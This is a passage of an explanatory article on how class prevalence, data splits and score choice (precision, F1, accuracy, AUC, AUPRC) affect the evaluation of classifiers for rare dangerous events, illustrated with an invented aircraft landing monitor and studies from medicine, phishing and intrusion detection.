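# Evaluating classifiers for rare dangerous events: class balance, data splits and the choice of score

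## What a rare-event safety classifier is and how it is tested

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes. A rare-event safety classifier sorts them into dangerous and harmless when dangerous cases are a small share of the total. Engineers use such programs to detect aircraft about to land hard, gearboxes about to fail, hospital patients developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and harmful requests to a language model. They mostly build them by machine learning rather than by writing the rules by hand. They run an algorithm over many past cases with known outcomes, and the algorithm adjusts a formula until the formula separates the two classes as well as it can.

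By convention, a dangerous case is called a *positive* and a harmless case a *negative*. The *prevalence* is the share of all cases that are positive.

In an invented example, an airline fits its aircraft with a monitor that warns the crew during the approach if the landing looks likely to be dangerous. The fleet flies 100,000 approaches, of which 100 are dangerous, a prevalence of 0.1%. How good the monitor is depends on how it handles both the 100 dangerous approaches and the other 99,900.

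### From data to alarm

The monitor takes in measurements such as airspeed, rate of descent and wind, and returns a number called the score. In many models the score runs from 0 to 1 and builders read it as a probability, so 0.75 means a 75% chance of danger. This reading is valid only if about 75% of the approaches that score 0.75 are dangerous, a property called calibration. Someone must also choose a *threshold*, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score is above it.

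Google's machine-learning course page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a spam filter as its example. One email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder; with a threshold of 0.95, only the first does. Google advises against using 0.5, which means "more likely than not", where one class is rare or one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Landing approaches meet both conditions. An approach with a 10% chance of ending badly is a hundred times as risky as the average one in the landing example. Any crew would want to be warned about it, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would give no warning.

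Raising the threshold cuts the number of alarms, real and false alike, and lowering it does the reverse. For a given model, then, fewer misses generally come at the price of more false alarms, and the choice of threshold is a choice about which mistakes to put up with. The scores defined below all describe a model at one fixed threshold. (AUC, a popular alternative, summarises a model over every threshold at once.)

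### Four outcomes and five scores

Suppose that at its chosen threshold the monitor raises an alarm on 80% of dangerous approaches and on 5% of harmless ones. The first figure is its *recall*, which doctors call sensitivity and engineers often call the true positive rate. The second is its *false-alarm rate*, also known as the false positive rate, or one minus specificity. Multiplying each by the number of approaches it applies to gives the monitor's record in service:

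| | Dangerous approach | Harmless approach |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 80 caught (true positives, TP) | 4,995 false alarms (false positives, FP) |
| **No alarm** | 20 missed (false negatives, FN) | 94,905 correctly ignored (true negatives, TN) |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 |

Recall and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from a single column of this table. *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are real, and it is calculated from the top row. The monitor raises 5,075 alarms, and 80 of them are on dangerous approaches, so its precision is 1.6%, or about one in 63.

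That number is not obvious from "80% recall, 5% false alarms". It arises because the 5% applies to a group 999 times as large as the group the 80% applies to. Raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds 999 false alarms, while raising recall by one percentage point catches one more dangerous approach.

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. If the two values are 80% and 1.6%, F1 is 3.1%, while their ordinary average is about 41%. The table below compares the monitor with a rule that never raises an alarm.

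| Score | Formula | Monitor | Never-alarm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 1.6% | undefined (no alarms) |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 3.1% | 0% |

The never-alarm rule has the higher accuracy by almost five points, but it misses every dangerous approach. Google makes the same point with a prevalence of 1%, where a model that always predicts "negative" reaches 99% accuracy "despite being useless". Accuracy gives every case equal weight, so when 999 cases in 1,000 are harmless, it mostly measures how the classifier treats harmless cases. Recall alone is just as easy to game, since a classifier that always raises the alarm has a recall of 100%. A published accuracy figure means little without the number of dangerous cases missed,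 as does a published recall figure without the number of false alarms.

### Training, validation and test sets

Builders measure any of these scores by running the classifier on cases whose outcomes they already know. The model must not have been trained on these cases, because a flexible model can overfit, meaning that it nearly memorizes its training cases but does badly on new ones.

Builders therefore divide their data into three sets, which EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, defines in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The model learns its behaviour from the *training set*. Builders use the *validation set* to tune settings that training leaves fixed, such as the number of layers in a neural network, and they commonly choose the threshold on it too. They use the *test set* to assess the finished model, and it must be independent of the training set. The EU's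 AI Act now contains a similar division. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe testing data as the basis for "an independent evaluation" that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service.

A builder needs a validation set as well as training and test sets. Google's *Datasets*, another page of the course, describes a builder with only the last two, who trains a model, looks at the test result, changes something and tries again. After enough rounds, the model fits the peculiarities of that particular test set. A validation set can be used for this trial and error, so that the test set stays untouched until the end. Google warns that even then both sets "wear out" with repeated use, and recommends collecting fresh data. This is slow when the danger is rare, because at the prevalence in the example the airline must fly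 about 1,000 approaches for each new positive. Each positive that goes into the test set also leaves one fewer for training.

A test set can fail to be independent of the training set without anyone noticing. In one of Google's examples, a spam filter reaches 99% precision on its training set and, suspiciously, the same on its test set. The builders had not removed duplicate emails before splitting the data, so some of the test emails were also in the training set. This is a simple case of *leakage*, in which a model or its designer has information during testing that would not be available once the model is in use.

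A test set should also be representative, which EASA defines as having key characteristics distributed similarly to those in the system's intended application. Prevalence is surely one of those characteristics, and builders of rare-event classifiers often change it in their data on purpose.

### Why builders balance their data

A *balanced set* holds about as many positives as negatives, whatever the prevalence in service. A *natural-prevalence set* keeps positives as rare as they are in service. Balancing is partly a practical choice. A random sample of 1,000 approaches from the example would contain, on average, one dangerous approach, which is too few to learn much from. It is far easier to gather every dangerous approach on record and add a similar number of harmless ones.

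The other reason is that many learning algorithms in effect try to make as few mistakes as possible, counting every mistake the same. The never-alarm rule makes 100 errors and the monitor makes 5,015, so the never-alarm rule does better by that count. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) shows that if there are η harmless cases for every dangerous one, the rule with the fewest errors raises an alarm only when the measurements are at least η times as likely in a dangerous case as in a harmless one. In the landing example η is 999, and few approaches will provide evidence that strong.

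The effect is easiest to see in an idealised case where the measurements of each class follow a bell curve of the same shape, with the two centres Δ standard deviations apart. Leaving aside the correction that Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué make for small samples, the recall of the error-minimising rule is

Φ(Δ/2 − ln η / Δ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With Δ = 2, recall is 84% when the classes are equal in number, 31% at 20 negatives to one positive, and 0.7% at 999 to one. Dangerous cases are just as distinguishable at the end of that series as at the beginning.

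Real learners behave in much the same way. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué took a balanced set of genomic data and removed positives step by step until negatives outnumbered them 100 to one, training seven kinds of model along the way. For the simpler models, such as logistic regression (which weights each measurement and adds them up), recall fell from about 0.75–0.80 on balanced data to nearly zero at 20 to one. At 100 to one, in a run with 400 training cases, logistic regression caught no positives, while a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, still found a few. Precision rose for most models because the few alarms they still raised were usually right. Removing positives changes both the class ratio and the number of positives available to learn from, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The formula also suggests lowering the threshold, which leaves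 the data unchanged, but experiments are needed to show whether that is enough for real learners.

Builders who balance the classes have two basic methods. *Undersampling* removes negatives, which may discard useful information. *Oversampling* adds positives. The simplest form duplicates existing positives, which encourages the model to fit those particular cases too closely. A widely used alternative, SMOTE, creates synthetic positives by interpolating between real ones that are close together. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reviews both methods and many refinements.

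Neither method can add a kind of danger that was never recorded. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance*, give the example of small firms that disappear from the data when they go bankrupt, while the survivors remain. Bankruptcy then looks rarer among small firms than it is. Balancing the totals does not correct this distortion, and a test set drawn from the same records will not reveal it because it is distorted in the same way. Hosseininasab and Shugan do not argue that all rare-event data have this problem, and they point out that the records alone cannot show whether a given data set does. Finding out requires knowing how the cases came to be recorded.

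All of this applies to training data, and a test set serves a different purpose. If a builder balances the data before splitting them, the test set will be balanced too, and the landing monitor's precision on it would look far higher than 1.6%.

### Two ways to fail

The 20 missed approaches are the obvious failure. The danger was there and the crew heard nothing.

The 4,995 false alarms can also change how people respond to the system. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, nearly all safety-related workplaces have large numbers of false alarms, because designers set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Operators who keep meeting false alarms may come to trust the system less, react more slowly and respond less often, which researchers call the "cry wolf" phenomenon. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing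 Wearable Sensors* recounts a fatal example from a fishing vessel off the coast of Scotland. Its flood alarm kept waking the crew for nothing, so they switched it off. In April 2016 the boat flooded and three of them drowned.

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a study of warnings about road hazards, cites some simulator experiments in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to comply, and others in which compliance stayed about the same whatever the false-alarm rate. So a precision of 1.6% does not by itself prove that crews will ignore the landing monitor. But if they ignored half of its alarms and could not tell the real ones from the false ones, they would act on only 40 of the 100 dangerous approaches, even though the monitor's recall would still be 80%.

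Evidence on the two failures comes from the mathematics of the scores, controlled experiments on balancing and splitting data, published aviation classifiers, benchmark tests of monitors for language models, and observations of alarms in use. Only the observations include the people who have to respond to the alarms.

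## How the share of dangerous cases in a test set changes each score

Suppose the airline tests its landing monitor on a balanced set of 100 dangerous approaches and 100 harmless ones. The same monitor as before raises an alarm on 80 of the dangerous approaches and 5 of the harmless ones, so 94% of its 85 alarms are real, compared with 1.6% in service. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the share of dangerous approaches differs. A little algebra gives the precision for any share.

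### Precision and F1 at any prevalence

Let p be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate. Out of N cases, pN are dangerous and (1 − p)N are harmless, so the classifier raises pRN real alarms and (1 − p)FN false ones. With these counts, N cancels from the formula for precision, which becomes

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

The formula for F1 becomes

F1 = 2pR / (pR + (1 − p)F + p).

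The ratio of real alarms to false ones, p/(1 − p) × R/F, is easier to work out mentally. The landing monitor has an R/F of 16, so on a balanced set it raises 16 real alarms for each false one. In service, p/(1 − p) is 1/999, so it raises about 62 false alarms for each real one. Catching every dangerous approach with the same 5% false-alarm rate would raise precision to only 2.0%. Halving the false-alarm rate with recall unchanged would raise it to 3.1%.

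The table below shows the landing monitor's scores as dangerous cases become rarer. Recall stays at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 5% throughout.

| Score | 50% dangerous | 10% | 1% | 0.1% (in service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 94% | 64% | 14% | 1.6% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
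| Informedness | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1 of a rule that flags everything | 0.667 | 0.182 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

As dangerous cases become rarer, the monitor's precision falls sharply, but its accuracy rises towards 95%, the share of harmless cases it classifies correctly. The accuracy of a rule that never raises an alarm rises further, from 50% on a balanced test set to 99.9% in service.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no facts, whether there was an alarm and whether there was danger. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose alarms are unrelated to the danger. If a is the share of all cases that raise an alarm, it equals

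(R − F) × √(p(1 − p)) / √(a(1 − a)).

As p shrinks, the top of this fraction goes to zero, while the bottom levels off at a value set by the false-alarm rate. As a result, a builder who picks the threshold that maximises the Matthews correlation will pick higher and higher thresholds as events get rarer, and will end up close to a rule that never raises an alarm (Nikolopoulos, 2025, *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*).

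### Scores that stay the same

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate. Informedness is recall minus the false-alarm rate. Neither definition includes p, the share of dangerous cases, so the monitor's balanced accuracy is 0.875 and its informedness is 0.75 on any mix of cases. AUC doesn't depend on p either.

This makes such scores convenient for comparing results from test sets with different mixes, but it also means they don't measure the alarm burden. A quiet monitor that catches 76% of dangerous approaches with a false-alarm rate of 1% has the same informedness, 0.75, as a loud one that catches 95% with a false-alarm rate of 20%. The original monitor also scores 0.75. Over 100,000 approaches, the quiet monitor raises 1,075 alarms and the loud one 20,075.

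When models are ranked by informedness, a gain of one percentage point in recall offsets a rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate. At the fleet's prevalence, this means that catching one more dangerous approach offsets 999 more false alarms.

Nikolopoulos defends exchange rates of this sort. On this view, missing a rare event often costs more the rarer the event is, roughly in proportion to 1/p, and a score should therefore depend on recall and the false-alarm rate alone. That is plausible for the collapse of a banking system. It is much less obviously true of a warning in a cockpit, where each false alarm takes up the crew's attention during a landing. (Nikolopoulos also lists balanced accuracy among the scores whose trade-off shifts with prevalence, which looks like a slip.)

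### What a rule with no information scores

A rule that raises an alarm on every case has R = 1 and F = 1. Its precision is p, and its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). On a balanced set, where p = 0.5, its F1 is 0.667.

Among rules that ignore the measurements, flagging every case gives the highest F1. If a rule flags a random share q of all cases, recall and the false-alarm rate both equal q, and F1 is 2pq/(p + q), where p is the share of dangerous cases. This rises with q until the rule flags everything. On a balanced set, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, so a published score of 0.70 is a weak result. In service, where dangerous cases are rare, the same baseline is 0.002.

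A monitor with skill can score below the baseline of flagging everything. On a balanced set, a monitor that catches half of the dangerous approaches with a 5% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.645, slightly below the baseline. In service, its F1 is about ten times the baseline's.

The same reversal can happen between two serious candidates. The loud monitor beats the quiet one on a balanced set, with an F1 of 0.88 against 0.86, but in service the loud monitor scores 0.009 and the quiet one 0.13. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show two classifiers changing places like this in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*. They point out that an author could exploit the effect by reporting results at whichever class ratio favours their own method, and they recommend plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting a single value.

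### The base-rate fallacy

People commit the *base-rate fallacy* when they judge what an alarm means from the quality of the detector and forget how rare the danger is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), a computer security paper, is the best-known statement of the problem for automated alarms. It begins with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

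Axelsson then imagines a small computer network with a few dozen users and one security officer, who also has other duties. The machines write a million log records a day. Attackers make at most two attempts a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so at most about two records in 100,000 are evidence of an intrusion. At that rate, a detector that catches all of these records needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of the records, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion record.

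Axelsson also calculated the probability that a case is harmless when the detector raises no alarm, and found it close to 100% for almost any detector. It is this high largely because dangerous cases are rare. When the landing monitor raises no alarm, the approach is harmless 99.98% of the time, but 99.9% of all approaches are harmless anyway.

An intrusion detector is limited more by "its ability to suppress false alarms" than by its ability to recognise an attack, according to the August 2000 journal version of Axelsson's paper, whose conclusion is reproduced in Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012). Axelsson therefore argued that builders should report false alarms relative to the number of intrusions they expect to detect, because dividing false alarms by the vast number of harmless records makes almost any detector look good.

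Axelsson had no measurements of how often intrusions happen and described the probabilities as subjective. The argument holds even if they are fairly inaccurate. If intrusions were ten times as common, the tolerable false-alarm rate would still be only about one in 10,000. The 1999 paper also states Axelsson's belief that an officer would learn to ignore a detector with low precision, but arithmetic cannot test that claim.

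### Restating precision at the expected prevalence

Because R and F do not depend on p, a builder can measure them on a test set with any mix of dangerous and harmless cases, then calculate the precision expected in service. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018), an earlier paper by Brabec and Machlica, gives a version that starts from the raw counts. The builder multiplies the real alarms by the ratio of the prevalence in service to the prevalence in the test set, multiplies the false alarms by the corresponding ratio for harmless cases, and computes precision as usual.

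For the balanced test of the landing monitor, the multipliers are 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for dangerous cases and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for safe ones. The 80 real alarms become 0.16 and the 5 false alarms become 9.99, so precision is 0.16/10.15, or 1.6%, the same as in service.

The 2018 paper still advised builders to make the test set as similar as possible to the conditions of actual use, with this correction as a fallback. Two years later Brabec and colleagues argued against discarding examples from a test set to reach the right prevalence. They had 50,000 photographs, of which one in 1,000 showed an agama lizard, and wanted precision–recall curves for a prevalence of one in 100. Reaching that prevalence by discarding negatives at random left 5,000 photographs, and when they repeated this 30 times the curves varied considerably. Keeping every photograph and applying the formula avoids the error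 introduced by random discarding.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) proposes using the same arithmetic to recalculate precision as if all classes were equally common, so that results from different data sets can be compared. This adjustment would be wrong for a rare danger, because it would give the landing monitor a precision of about 94% whatever the share of dangerous cases in the test data.

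Real data from phishing detection can be used to check the correction. For *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) collected hundreds of thousands of web pages, some of them fakes built to steal passwords. They noted that several published detectors had been evaluated on test sets that were half phishing, then built test sets with prevalences from 24% down to 0.05%. Their best model, a neural network fine-tuned on the pages' text and addresses, had a precision of 97% on the 24% set when the threshold was set to catch 90% of phishing pages. This implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.74%. The middle column below uses this rate in the formula.

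| Phishing pages in the test set | Precision from the formula | Mean precision that Dalton and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 86% |
| 1% | 55% | 54% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 16% |
| 0.05% | 6% | 9% |

The agreement is close until phishing pages become very rare, where the measured precision is higher. Those test sets contain few phishing pages each, and averaging the precision over many such small sets may explain the difference. By either the measured or the calculated values, a model that looks nearly perfect when 24% of pages are phishing raises at least ten false alarms for each correct one when 0.05% are. Dalton and colleagues conclude that the strong results in the phishing literature are largely due to test sets with an unrealistically high share of phishing pages.

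The correction needs a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, which a balanced set is unlikely to give because it usually contains too few harmless cases. A much better landing monitor, with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would have a precision of 44% in service. On 100 harmless approaches, though, it would most likely raise no false alarms, and its restated precision would then be 100%. Brabec and colleagues note that even 10,000 harmless cases yield only about ten false alarms at that rate, so a few more or fewer would change the estimate substantially. A test set therefore needs a great many harmless cases, though it does not have to match the prevalence in service.

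### When recall and the false-alarm rate do not carry over

The correction also assumes that only the proportions of dangerous and harmless cases change between testing and use. Within each class, the same kinds of cases must appear in the same proportions. Brabec and colleagues build this assumption into their model from the start. The phishing sets met it because Dalton and colleagues drew them all from one pool, but many other test sets will not.

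Suppose a monitor catches 95% of obvious dangerous approaches, such as those with a very high rate of descent, and 30% of subtle ones. If a tenth of the dangerous approaches in the test set are subtle, its recall is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%. If half of those in service are subtle, its recall in service is 62.5%, so it misses 37.5% of dangerous approaches rather than the 11.5% the test suggested. Restating the precision does not reveal this drop in recall. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the precision is 1.2% in service, against the 1.7% expected from the test, and both look similarly poor.

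Unrepresentative negatives distort precision more. Suppose the original monitor raises false alarms on 1% of harmless approaches in calm air and 17% of those in gusty air. A quarter of the fleet's harmless approaches are gusty, so the overall rate is 5%. If the builder tests only on calm days, the restated precision is 7.4%, or about one real alarm in 14, but only about one in 63 of the alarms crews receive will be real.

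Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, ran into both problems with a program that scans share-index futures for the sudden price moves that follow economic announcements. They had the official release dates, so they could check every detection. They ran the program on three sets of candidate times:

| Candidate times | Share with a real announcement | Recall | Precision |
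|---|---|---|---|
| US central bank's meeting calendar | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month (jobs figures) | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 of each month (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 66% | 18% |

A missing scaling factor, which was a bug, made the program flag about 36% of ordinary price movements. Testing on the central bank's calendar could not reveal this, because every time on it was a real announcement, so false alarms were impossible. Averaging the precision of the two upper rows would have given an expected precision of 95.5% on the inflation dates.

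Huang and colleagues report that the formula comes within 3.3% of the measured precision in all three cases. However, they used each set's own recall, which a builder would not know before the classifier goes into service. Using the 90% recall and 36% false-alarm rate from the central bank's calendar gives an expected precision of about 23% on the inflation dates, against the 18% they measured. This estimate is far closer than 95.5%, but it is still about a quarter too high because of the change in recall.

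### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades under the name *spectrum bias*. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace it to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and tests make most of their errors on people near the dividing line, so a study that leaves those people out will make the test look more accurate than it is. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic, where the women are either well into pregnancy or only accompanying a friend.

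They also give a hypothetical example of how this affects restated precision. A study compares 40 hospital patients who have a bacterial infection with 60 patients from the orthopaedic clinic, and finds a recall of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. About 10% of a family doctor's patients with cold symptoms have such an infection, so the doctor restates the precision for that prevalence and gets 78%. A second study tests the general population and finds a recall of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. With those figures and the same, correct prevalence, the precision is 50%.

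Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021, *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*) trained neural networks at the Mayo Clinic to detect severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from electrocardiograms. They had usable records for 258,607 patients, about 2.5% of whom had severe stenosis. They trained one network on the full range of patients. For another, they removed everyone with mild or moderate stenosis, so it only had to distinguish severe cases from patients with none.

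On clear-cut patients like those it had learned from, the second network had a recall of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. On the full range of patients, recall was 83% but the false-alarm rate rose to 27%. At a prevalence of 2.5%, these rates imply a precision of about 12% for clear-cut patients and about 7% for the full range. The network trained on the full range did no worse on clear-cut patients, which suggests that the intermediate patients caused the drop in precision, and not merely the switch to a different data set. Tseng and colleagues had also excluded patients with several other valve problems from the clear-cut group, so milder stenosis may not explain the whole drop. They describe the effect as possibly modest, but in a screening programme with that prevalence it would mean about 107 more false alarms per 1,000 patients.

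The negatives in that experiment were too easy, but positives can also vary in difficulty. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* found that the dipstick test for urinary infections caught 92% of infections among 107 patients with many typical symptoms and 56% among 259 patients with few. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 79%, but doctors most need a test for the less obvious patients.

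The error can run in either direction. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a population in which the disease becomes rarer because everyone's underlying condition shifts away from the dividing line. Recall fell, as expected, but so did the false-alarm rate, and R/F went up. Restating precision from a hospital study would then overstate the test's ability to catch disease and understate its ability to avoid false alarms. The effect is not universal, since a review they cite of 23 meta-analyses found a significant link between prevalence and either recall or the false-alarm rate in about one in three.

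Test sets with too many obvious cases are still common. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review of software that reads chest X-rays, warns that vendors' data sets may contain more obvious disease than would appear in a screening programme. One countermeasure is to make the test harder, as Dalton and colleagues did by dropping some of the phishing pages that a classifier recognised with high confidence. This removes cases that inflate the score, but the remaining mix of easy and hard pages may not match the one that users encounter.

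It helps more if builders report recall separately for each kind of dangerous case, and the false-alarm rate for each kind of harmless one. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of breakdown for medical tests. An airline that knew its monitor caught 95% of obvious events and 30% of subtle ones could calculate recall for its own mix of events, just as it can recalculate precision for its own prevalence. It would still need to estimate what share of its dangerous approaches are subtle, and those are the ones most likely to be missing from its records.

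## What AUC measures, and the dispute over precision–recall curves

A builder comparing models often has not chosen a threshold yet, and different airlines may want different ones. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it can be calculated without choosing one. It is among the most widely used scores for classifiers.

### From a ranked list to a curve

Suppose the monitor scores nine approaches, four of them dangerous (D) and five harmless (H), and the builder lists them from the highest score to the lowest:

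D D H D H H D H H

When the threshold is above every score, there are no alarms, so recall and the false-alarm rate are both zero. The builder lowers the threshold past one approach at a time. Each D raises recall by a quarter, and each H raises the false-alarm rate by a fifth. Plotting recall on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis gives a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for PHM*, a talk on predicting machine failures, Eklund (2022) traces the curve to the 1940s, when researchers wanted to describe how well radar operators could tell aircraft from noise.

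AUC is the area under this staircase. Each H adds a column one-fifth wide and as tall as the recall reached so far. The five heights are 2/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.80. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because the dangerous approach scores higher in 16 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs of a dangerous approach and a harmless one. AUC is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. It is 0.5 for a model that ranks at random and 1 for a perfect one.

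If each harmless approach is replaced with ten copies of itself, the curve has ten times as many steps to the right, each a tenth as wide, so it does not move. The dangerous approach ranks above the harmless one in 160 of 200 pairs, which is still 80%. Prevalence does not affect the curve because each axis is a share within one class.

AUC is also unaffected by the size of the scores, since it depends only on their order. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of dividing a cancer model's probabilities by 100. The AUC stays the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would now fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

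### What an AUC of 0.96 can hide

The landing monitor has a recall of 80% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. To get a whole curve from that one point, assume that the scores of dangerous and harmless approaches follow bell curves of equal spread. The centres must then be Δ = 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard deviations apart. The difference between a random dangerous score and a random harmless one has mean Δ and standard deviation √2, so

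AUC = Φ(Δ/√2) = Φ(1.76) = 0.96,

and recall at any false-alarm rate F is Φ(Δ + Φ⁻¹(F)).

Even with a high AUC of 0.96, the monitor can miss most dangerous approaches. Suppose the airline decides that crews can tolerate only about 100 false alarms per 100,000 approaches, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, recall is 27%, so the monitor misses 73 of the 100 dangerous approaches.

AUC barely reflects this because false-alarm rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the plot's width and contribute less than 0.0003 of the 0.96 AUC. Rates above 5% take up 95% of the width, and at those rates crews would hear at least 4,995 false alarms for at most 100 real alarms.

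Two models with the same AUC can therefore behave very differently at the thresholds that matter. For example, a second monitor whose scores for dangerous approaches were spread 1.5 times as widely, with the centres 3.17 standard deviations apart, would also have an AUC of 0.96.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 approaches | Recall, landing monitor | Recall, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
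| 20% | 19,980 | 95% | 94% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 80% | 85% |
| 1% | 999 | 56% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 27% | 52% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 11% | 36% |

Within the airline's false-alarm limit, the rival catches nearly twice as many dangerous approaches. It does worse only at false-alarm rates above about 13%, which no airline would accept. These figures assume bell-shaped score distributions, and real scores may depart from that shape most in the tails, so a builder has to measure recall at low false-alarm rates rather than infer it from AUC.

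Eklund's talk includes real data from 12 aircraft engines, covering 25,746 flights, 14 of them with a fault. The model's AUC was 0.99. A looser threshold caught seven of the faults with 65 false alarms, and a stricter one caught three with 12. Eklund put the cost of a fault that forces an aircraft to turn back at $75,000, so the looser threshold pays for itself if a false alarm costs less than about $8,080, and the stricter one if it costs less than $18,750. But moving from the stricter to the looser threshold catches four more faults for 53 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs less than about $5,660. These break-even costs depend on the number of faults caught and false alarms at each threshold, which can't be worked out from the AUC alone.

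### The case for precision–recall curves

To fix this, Eklund proposes plotting precision against recall. Builders usually estimate the area under that curve, AUPRC, by *average precision*, the mean of the precision values at each positive's score. In the list of nine approaches, precision is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7 at the four Ds, so average precision is 0.83. A random ranking's precision equals the prevalence at every threshold, so the baseline for AUPRC is the prevalence, which is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.001 for the airline's fleet.

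On the fleet's approaches, the landing monitor has an AUPRC of about 0.18 and the rival about 0.47. Their AUCs are equal, but AUPRC correctly ranks the rival as the better model for this airline.

The recommendation goes back to *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006). It warned that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" when one class is much larger than the other, because a large change in the number of false alarms may barely change the false-alarm rate. It also proved that the two plots hold the same information for a given test set, since every point on one curve with recall above zero corresponds to exactly one point on the other. If one model's curve lies above another's in one plot, it also does in the other plot.

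It follows that the two areas can disagree about which model is better only when the curves cross. Davis and Goadrich gave an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One model ranked more than half of the positives near the very top and did badly on the rest. Its AUC was 0.813, against 0.875 for a second model, but its AUPRC was 0.514 against 0.038. (They also showed that joining distant points on a precision–recall curve with straight lines can be badly wrong. In one case it turned an area of 0.031 into 0.50.)

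Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the argument popular in biology. They simulated two models with an AUC of 0.8, one that put many positives at the top of the list and one that did not. Their score distributions imply that, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, recall is 18% for the first and 0.4% for the second. They then re-tested five published programs that search for microRNA genes, using 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUC (0.886) but an AUPRC of 0.054, while MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC (0.106) and an AUC of 0.772.

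### How the two areas weight mistakes

By the 2020s many researchers took it as common knowledge that AUPRC is the better score when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute this. They begin by writing both areas in the same form. Pick a random positive and use its score t as the threshold. Let F(t) be the false-alarm rate there and a(t) the share of all cases that raise an alarm. With prevalence p and E for the average over positives,

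AUC = 1 − E[F(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × E[F(t)/a(t)].

The two formulas differ only in the constant 1 − p and the division by a(t). For the landing monitor, the weight 1/a is about 20 at the threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate and nearly 800 at the one with a 0.1% rate. AUPRC therefore depends far more than AUC does on the cases near the top of the ranking, at any prevalence.

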